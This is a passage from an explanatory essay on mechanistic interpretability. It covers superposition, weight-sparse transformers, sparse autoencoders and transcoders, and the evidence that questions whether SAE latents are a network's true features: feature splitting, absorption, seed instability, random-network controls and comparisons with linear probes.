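The model most clearly shows that training finds overlapping directions if a network must represent more features than it has dimensions, those features are separate and rare, and a ReLU can filter out the interference. These conditions assume most of Claim 1. Elhage and colleagues put the features in by hand, as separate numbers in *x*, so the experiment could not have shown that a network's activations do not divide into features. Each feature was a single number with a single direction, so the experiment also could not have shown that a feature needs a plane or a curve. In terms of the ladder, the experiment assumes the first two properties and explains why a representation might lack the last two.

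The basic experiments also used features that were independent of one another. Real features are correlated, as wheels are with windows and French words are with other French words. Correlation changes which features can share a dimension with little interference. In a later version of the toy model, by Prieto and colleagues (2026), correlated features formed clusters and even circles instead of spreading as far apart as possible.

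This limits what a researcher may infer from a polysemantic neuron, though it doesn't count against superposition as an explanation of the dog neurons that carry a car signal. On the superposition account, the neuron's activity reflects clean features whose directions nobody has found yet. But the neuron would look the same if the layer's contents did not divide cleanly into features at all.

### Training the problem away

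If training causes neurons to become polysemantic, a different way of training might prevent it, as Olah and colleagues had hoped in 2020. The Anthropic group tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the method as training interpretable models by using a softmax activation function to make their activations sparse. A softmax divides a fixed total among the neurons and gives most of it to the neuron with the largest input. A feature therefore comes through more strongly when it has a neuron to itself than when it is spread thinly over many.

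The toy model suggests that such a method could increase the loss, because a new activation function adds no neurons. If it stops features from sharing neurons and the layer stays the same width, the layer has to drop some features. In the two-feature example at *p* = 0.1, dropping one feature produces nine times as much loss as sharing. If the layer keeps all the features, they still have to overlap somewhere.

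Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, restricted the weights instead. They describe superposition as the idea that an ordinary dense model approximates a much larger, untangled sparse network, and they tried to train something closer to that larger network directly. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. Because the limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, they could make the model wider without increasing that number.

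They trained small transformers on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another tells single quotes from double ones, and an attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information between positions in a text, carries the type of quote to the end of the string.

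They also checked that the model needs these circuits. When they deleted the few nodes in a circuit and left everything else intact, the model performed far worse on the task. They interpreted another circuit as tracking nested brackets by averaging over the text, and predicted from this that very long lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Such lists caused mistakes in both this model and comparable dense models.

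Individual weights may also become interpretable in weight-sparse models. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits, a difficulty Olah and colleagues described as 25 connections in one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense model it used as a control.

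Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

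Some evidence suggests that neurons can sometimes be made more readable without reducing performance. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Kong and colleagues (2026) in which splitting neurons into several sparser ones, with the number of nonzero weights held fixed, reduced measures of polysemanticity and raised accuracy on small logical tasks. The gains were largest where neurons had been most overloaded, as one would expect if a shortage of neurons had been the cause.

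Even the weight-sparse transformers have some polysemantic neurons. Some of the nodes that Gao and colleagues interpreted keep a single meaning across all of the training data, but others do not, and in harder tasks concepts still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that their models may be too narrow, with thousands of neurons per layer where millions might be necessary, or that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally advantageous, so that some would remain at any size. If the second explanation is right, no network, however large, would reliably dedicate a neuron to certain features, and the definition that Elhage and colleagues preferred would exclude them.

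## Features redefined as directions learned by sparse autoencoders

Two years before OpenAI built its weight-sparse models, Anthropic's interpretability group gave up on eliminating polysemantic neurons through training. The group had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Neurons in such models can still be polysemantic, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains why with a small example.

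Suppose exactly one of four equally common features is present at a time, each feature predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. A language model's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. The group decided to leave the model as it was and look for its features afterwards.

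### Recovering directions from their sums

According to the superposition hypothesis, each activation vector is the sum of a few feature directions from a long list, so the same directions must recur in different combinations across millions of vectors. Dictionary learning is the task of finding this list from the vectors alone.

Finding each direction's activation is hard even when the directions are already known. For example, a layer with 512 neurons gives only 512 numbers from which to work out the activations of 4,096 directions, so infinitely many combinations fit. To get a useful answer, one has to assume that most of the activations are zero. Even then, finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

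Bricken and colleagues tried several established algorithms before choosing a weaker one, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because it can learn from billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself could not access, since the model is certainly not solving NP-hard problems inside a layer. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that contains neurons, so it should be about as good as the model at reading features out of superposition.

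The first half of an SAE, the encoder, multiplies an activation vector *x* by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. This gives one activation *f*ᵢ for each entry, or latent, in the dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a fixed direction *d*ᵢ and adds the active ones together to rebuild the vector:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce a loss with two parts:

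*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total activation of the latents. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector, by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. The loss doesn't specify what the latents should mean or account for what the model does with the vector afterwards.

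For example, suppose an SAE receives the activation vector (2, 0.1) and has three latents with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses these directions as its weights, with a bias of −0.2 for each latent. The decoder has no bias, and λ is 0.4. The weighted sums are 2, 0.1 and −1.28. The bias lowers them to 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48, and the ReLU changes the negative values to 0. The decoder returns 1.8A, which is (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.77.

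This dictionary could have reconstructed the vector perfectly as 2A + 0.1B, with a penalty of 0.84, or as 2.6A + 0.9B + C, with a penalty of 1.8. But the loss is lowest for a slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses only one latent. The loss is also lower when that latent's activation is 1.8 than when it is the more accurate 2, a side effect of the penalty called shrinkage.

Researchers choose the number of latents and the value of λ before training. A dictionary with more latents can represent rarer and more specific patterns, often because several narrow latents replace a broad one. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active per vector and makes the reconstruction less accurate. Neither setting has an obviously correct value. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues varied λ and found a smooth trade-off between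 sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into sparse parts.

A sparse autoencoder's low loss does not prove that its latents are meaningful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own latent. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent at a time, but reveal nothing about how the activations are organized.

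### Four thousand latents from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, small enough that they could trace each latent's effect on the output almost directly. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and concentrated on one with 4,096 latents. Their later analyses excluded the 168 latents that never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens and the 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million.

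Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on the strongest activations, he looked at examples from evenly spaced levels of activation and scored each level separately, for a total of 412 levels from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median score for a level of a latent was 12, and the group considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

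The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only one person, who worked on the project, rated the units. An automated test also found a gap between latents and neurons, though a much smaller one. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then used it to judge which tokens that unit would make more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

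The most thorough case study concerns a latent for Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training text are in Arabic script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25 percent when the latent is barely active to 98 percent at high activations. Removing the latent's contribution during a run made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing the latent at its highest observed value made the model generate Arabic script.

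No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic. The neuron whose activity is most similar to the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it. The latent's direction draws on at least 27 neurons, so someone studying the model neuron by neuron would almost certainly have missed it. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first latent.

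Bricken and colleagues say they picked the Arabic script latent, and similar ones for Hebrew and DNA sequences, because they were easy to test. Arabic script has its own set of characters, so a program can check whether a token belongs to it. Most latents, such as those that fire on text about fantasy games, cannot be checked this way.

The group also tested whether the latents reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. They shuffled the entries of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, and the group could not find sensible interpretations for the others. So training adds structure that the SAE finds, but the single-token latents from the shuffled model were interpretable too.

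To test how much of the layer the latents capture together, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the increase in the model's text-prediction loss. The loss rose 21 percent as much as it did when the activations were set to zero, so by this measure the 4,096 latents recover 79 percent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, trained with the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5 percent. This measure covers all of the latents, including any that nobody can interpret.

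### The same method on a residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues, a group outside the large laboratories, had published a similar study a few weeks earlier. They worked mainly on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Training one of their SAEs took less than an hour on one GPU.

They scored latents with the method OpenAI had used on GPT-2 XL's neurons. Their latents scored higher than single coordinates, random directions and principal components. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions with unusually uneven activity, came closest and matched the SAE by layer 4. In the last layer, the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. The first five latents in one dictionary, which were not hand-picked, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The average latent was easier to interpret than the average neuron but still lacked a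 clear meaning.

Their best evidence came from patching. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". The researchers ran a second version with a different name in Bob's place and recorded the activations of the latents. They then copied some of these activations into the original run, trying to make the model's predictions match those for the second sentence with as few changes as possible. This took fewer changes with latents than with principal components, but a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lost this advantage. Because the copied values came from a real run, the test shows that the latents carry information the model uses when they are active at ordinary strengths.

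These SAEs also lost a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so its predictions had become much less certain.

### Millions of latents

Both 2023 studies used models far smaller than commercial ones, so the method might still have failed on larger models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al.) reported SAEs for the middle of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

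The latents responded to much more abstract things than the one-layer model's latents did. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had learned only from text. Another fired when a program used the misspelled variable "rihgt", but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents errors in code. A third fired on the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function added them only by calling another function.

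The researchers then steered the model by fixing latents at artificial values. With the bridge latent at ten times its highest natural activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the code-error latent made the model output an error message for a correct program, and setting it far below zero made the model respond as if a faulty program had worked. Raising the addition latent made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and describe the function as adding its inputs.

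The last result is particularly informative because the latent changed the answer to a calculation as well as the topic of conversation. But all of these interventions were several times stronger than any activation in normal use. They show that a direction can push the model toward a concept, but are weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction as much in normal use. Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the latents were just copies of neurons in earlier layers. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any earlier neuron.

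In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Instead of a sparsity penalty, it used a TopK encoder, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the invented example with *k* = 1, this avoids the shrinkage by keeping latent A at its full value of 2. The SAE also had a smaller share of dead latents, which never fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only 7 percent of its latents were dead, compared with 65 percent in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

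Gao and colleagues tested causal effects by removing latents rather than steering with them, mainly in the small model GPT-2. Removing one latent affected the predictions for relatively few tokens, whereas removing one coordinate of the residual stream affected most of them. They were cautious about GPT-4, where many of the latents they looked at still fired on unrelated things. They also criticized the usual measure of how much of a model an SAE captures, which uses setting the activations to zero as the baseline. Their SAE recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's performance by this measure, but zeroing the residual stream destroys a model's predictions, so almost any SAE scores well. They preferred to report that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

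### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what a layer contains, but not how those contents produce the next layer's, which is what the circuits of Claim 2 describe. Training one SAE on each side of an MLP layer doesn't explain this connection, because the neurons in between are still polysemantic and the effect of one latent on another depends on what else is active.

A transcoder addresses this problem with a different training target. Like an SAE, it has an encoder, sparse latents and a decoder, but it takes an MLP layer's input vector and learns to predict the layer's output vector. It can then replace the layer, with many rarely active latents in place of the original neurons. The direct link between a latent in one transcoder and a latent in a later one is a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction with the later latent's encoder weights.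 If that number is 0.6 and the earlier latent has an activation of 3, it contributes 1.8 to the later latent's weighted sum. Olah and colleagues had wanted weights that people could read in this way, without having to consider 25 possible connections for each one.

A cross-layer transcoder lets a latent that reads from one layer contribute to the outputs of several later layers. This helps when a model builds up the same feature over several layers, which separate dictionaries would show as a chain of near-copies. Researchers call the model with its MLP layers replaced by the transcoder a replacement model. For a particular prompt, they can draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly active latents and whose arrows show how much each node contributed to the next, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt,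 so the graph shows what the model did with the information that attention moved, but not why attention moved it.

Attribution graphs became Anthropic's main published use of learned dictionaries in 2025. The same year, OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers in an attempt to get readable circuits without a learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the work of Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic among recent discoveries of circuits in large language models, and treats transcoders and replacement models as methods separate from SAEs. SAEs remained in wide use elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work that uses them to remove knowledge from a model, filter training data, search documents and strengthen refusals.

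An SAE latent is a component of a vector that the model produced, whereas a transcoder latent is a step in a substitute computation that may reach nearly the same output in a different way. An attribution graph built from transcoder latents is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it by intervening on that model.

### From a latent to a property

The word "feature" changed meaning during this work. In 2020 it meant a function of the input that, in the interesting cases, responds to some describable property, and in *Toy Models* it meant a property to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron. By 2024 it often meant an entry in an SAE's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues use the word both for the meaningful concepts that a model represents and for the hidden units of the SAE. Cunningham and colleagues had distinguished "network features",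 the unknown directions from which a model builds its activations, from "dictionary features", the directions the SAE learns, and hoped that every network feature would have a close match in the dictionary. Gao and colleagues mostly call the learned units "latents".

An SAE's decoder assigns every latent a direction, so "features are directions" is true of latents by construction, and no experiment with SAEs could refute it. Researchers also choose the number of latents, so the 34 million in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them dead, is not a count of the model's concepts. SAE results support Claim 1 only to the extent that latents correspond to properties the model represents.

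Being easy to interpret is the weakest evidence of this. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theory of causal inference to interpretability, classifies automated explanations as evidence of association, not of a causal role in the model's behavior. It also cites a finding that automated explanations can score highly even on random structure, so a control like the shuffled network is essential.

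Interventions provide better evidence, partly because the SAE never sees what the model does with its activations. Bricken and colleagues argue that if a latent still affects the output as its interpretation predicts, it must be connected to the layer's function and can't only reflect patterns in the text. This argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the SAE has found the correct direction. If a latent's direction has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction the model uses, steering along it still produces 80 percent of the intended push. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an intervention supports a claim about what happens when researchers change a given part of the model under the conditions they tested, but doesn't show whether other descriptions would fit the results equally well.

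Agreement between methods can help show whether a latent is a real feature or an artifact of the method. Latents in the one-layer model had a median correlation of 0.72 with their best match in the second transformer, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But both dictionaries came from the same procedure and the same kind of text, so they could share the same mistakes. The latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, has stronger support. The Anthropic group had already found a neuron for base64 in its softmax models, which had a different design and needed no SAE, and two methods with different assumptions are less likely to produce the same artifact.

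Joshi and colleagues argue that activations alone can't settle the matter, because hidden variables provably can't be recovered without labels unless one makes further assumptions. Among other things, they suggest training an autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under certain conditions, it can then provably recover the concepts that change. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them.

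The latent for Arabic script does very well by these standards. It is specific, has the expected effect on the output, and has a counterpart in another model. But it does not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where another latent activates instead. Other latents respond to the first parts of characters that the model receives as two tokens. There is strong evidence that the model represents Arabic script, but this dictionary divides that representation among several latents.

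## Whether a network has one correct set of features

If one dictionary divides Arabic script among several latents, another might divide it differently. This matters for Claim 1 because a network's fundamental units should depend on the network, not on how many latents a researcher chooses, which texts the SAE learns from, or the random seed that determines the SAE's starting weights. The units also shouldn't be combinations of smaller ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic.

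Completeness is the least clear of these requirements. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Anthropic considered even its dictionary of 34 million latents orders of magnitude short of a complete set, but did not precisely define a complete set.

A dictionary may fail these tests because the network has no canonical set of features or because it has one that the SAE didn't find. Only the first explanation would count against features as fundamental units. Comparing dictionaries can't show which explanation is right, so the most useful experiments are those in which researchers know the right answer from another source.

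### Latents that split

Bricken and colleagues had already seen in 2023 that latents change with dictionary size. In their one-layer model, a small dictionary had a single latent for base64. A larger one had three, one each for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this feature splitting. According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken's group also conjectured that a large enough dictionary might identify the model's true features, in which case splitting should eventually stop.

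Splitting shows that a dictionary's contents depend on its size, but it isn't evidence against features and can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone who wants to know whether a token starts with either form of the letter can check both latents.

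### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a more serious problem in the same study, which used first letters because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. They looked for the corresponding latents in a public collection of SAEs for the model. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

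In one SAE for an early layer, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation vector.

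Chanin and colleagues found that removing latent 1085, the "short" latent, harmed the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. When they first subtracted the probe's direction from latent 1085, removing the remainder had no significant effect. The latent had taken over representing "starts with S" for this word, a phenomenon they call feature absorption.

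The sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for combining features in one latent. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, and each has a value of 1 when present. With one latent for each, the word "short" activates both, for a penalty of 2λ. The SAE could instead point the second latent along the diagonal between the two directions. Activating that latent alone, at √2, rebuilds the same vector exactly, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The first latent must then stay inactive on "short", which the encoder can ensure with a negative weight along the "short" direction.

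This works because "short" always starts with S. If the second feature often occurred without the first, the diagonal latent would add a false "starts with S" each time. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (present 5 percent of the time) occurred only alongside another (present 25 percent), the SAE learned the absorbed solution for these two and still recovered the others. At these frequencies, ignoring shrinkage, absorption lowers the average penalty for the pair from 0.30λ to 0.27λ without worsening the reconstruction.

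Their measure of absorption in language models is conservative. It counts a case only when none of the latents for a letter activate, the probe gives the right letter, and a single other latent aligned with the probe has a much larger effect than the rest. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. The Arabic-script latent that doesn't activate on "al-" looks like a similar case.

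Absorption is evidence against SAEs and, if anything, supports the view that features are directions. The probe found a direction for "starts with S", and the model relied on that direction even for "short". In practice, absorption makes it hard to interpret a latent's inactivity. For example, a latent that seems to track deception might not activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

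### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. An SAE's output is a sum of its latents' contributions, so researchers can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and see whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates something already there, and they can replace its counterparts with it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity. In GPT-2 Small, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

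A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,536 latents had 657 novel ones compared with an SAE half its size. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, compared with a difference of 0.29 for the larger SAE. So the smaller SAE was missing information, not just describing it more coarsely. The error was still falling at 98,304 latents, the largest size tested. This would be expected if the model has more features than any of these SAEs can represent, so it isn't evidence against features.

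Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and none of them would match any of the network's six features. As with absorption, the larger dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses one combined latent instead of two.

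To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In another test, GPT-4o-mini was given the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and correctly picked the latent's own explanation from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

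The meta-SAE's results are good evidence that latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include something specific to Einstein. The network may also give related concepts similar directions, as the later version of the toy model did with correlated features. An Einstein direction similar to the one for scientists would break down in much the same way even if the model used it as a single unit. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and the last looks more like an association than a component.

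Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and researchers are still trying to define them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for example, proposes an "atomic interpretable unit" as a standard for judging SAEs and reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the latents in a dictionary have no inherent order, they paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent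 as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. The exact threshold probably matters little, because the similarities formed two distinct groups, one high and one low. Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had very good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was matched with in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words.

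One explanation is that the network has more features than a dictionary can hold, and each run learns a different sample of them. If every feature were equally likely to be learned, a latent found in one run would have a 58 percent chance of being missing from any other run, and about a 1 percent chance (0.58⁸) of being missing from eight others. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 percent of latents occurred in only one. Sampling can explain this only if there are many features that any given run is unlikely to find. The unshared latents may instead be artifacts of particular runs. Paulo and Belrose also suggest that, if some features are not straight directions, different runs may approximate them with different sets of directions.

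The result also depends on the kind of SAE, as those with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries decreased it. More data may not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding data helps less and less, and concludes that functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features.

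Seed instability shows that a single SAE's dictionary is not the one correct list of features, but such a list may still exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data that had a correct list. They made each 100-coordinate vector by adding together directions from a list of 3,200, using 20 on average. They then trained four kinds of SAE, setting the number of latents to the true value of 3,200 and the average number active to the true value of 20.

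When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered almost none of them, although their reconstructions explained about two-thirds of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of vectors instead of in each vector, recovered only three directions. The fourth kind, the ordinary TopK SAE, recovered 99.9 percent. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

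So an SAE can miss a correct set of features even when the data consist entirely of those features. Its failure to find one in a language model is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one. Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that a dictionary is right. TopK was the most accurate in this experiment but among the less stable in Paulo and Belrose's. The sparsity penalty rewards absorption in every run, so different runs can make the same mistake.

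### Random networks and random directions

Many arguments for SAEs rely on how interpretable their latents are. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretable latents depend on anything the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same average and spread, and trained SAEs on the resulting models. They then had a language model explain the latents and scored how well the explanations predicted where the latents fired.

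In the larger models, these explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was wider in small models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that the same token no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

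This suggests that much of the interpretability comes from the text. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions from a list, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *WDz*. This changes the directions but not the sparse values *z*, so an SAE may still be able to find those values. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in toy models, along with signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

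In later layers, however, the latents of trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those of random models continued to fire on one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Their experiment gives reason to doubt average explanation scores as evidence for features, but it doesn't show that networks lack features.

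Korznikov and colleagues left the network intact and restricted the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for unrestricted SAEs, and did nearly as well when a single latent had to identify a concept such as sentiment. They matched unrestricted SAEs at targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. This last result is the most troubling because interventions had seemed to provide better evidence than explanations.

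But these directions were not very random, because training could still change them substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting value. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions completely, the reconstructions explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for an unrestricted SAE, and editing scores fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. Learning the directions therefore helps, but less than one would expect if an SAE had to find the model's own features to score well. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

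### Linear probes do better

A dictionary could be arbitrary and still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed in kind from the training prompts. They reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

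*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looks for conditions that might favor SAEs, including scarce data, mislabeled examples and classes of very different sizes. In theory, a classifier that chooses among a few meaningful latents should need fewer examples than one that weighs every coordinate. But classifiers built on latents did not consistently beat the baselines, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the results. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and low-quality datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

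These comparisons count against SAEs as a tool for the tasks tested, but they give some support to the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. A linear probe is itself a direction, so its success shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the concept. It doesn't show that the concept is a unit of the network, because training the probe can find a useful weighted sum of many separate features, and the network may not use that sum.

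Probes also need labeled examples, so researchers have to know which concept they are looking for. Peng and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), argue that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. This division seems reasonable, but the probe comparisons don't test it, and absorption and seed instability would make discovery less reliable too.

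### Fixing the dictionary or dropping the demand

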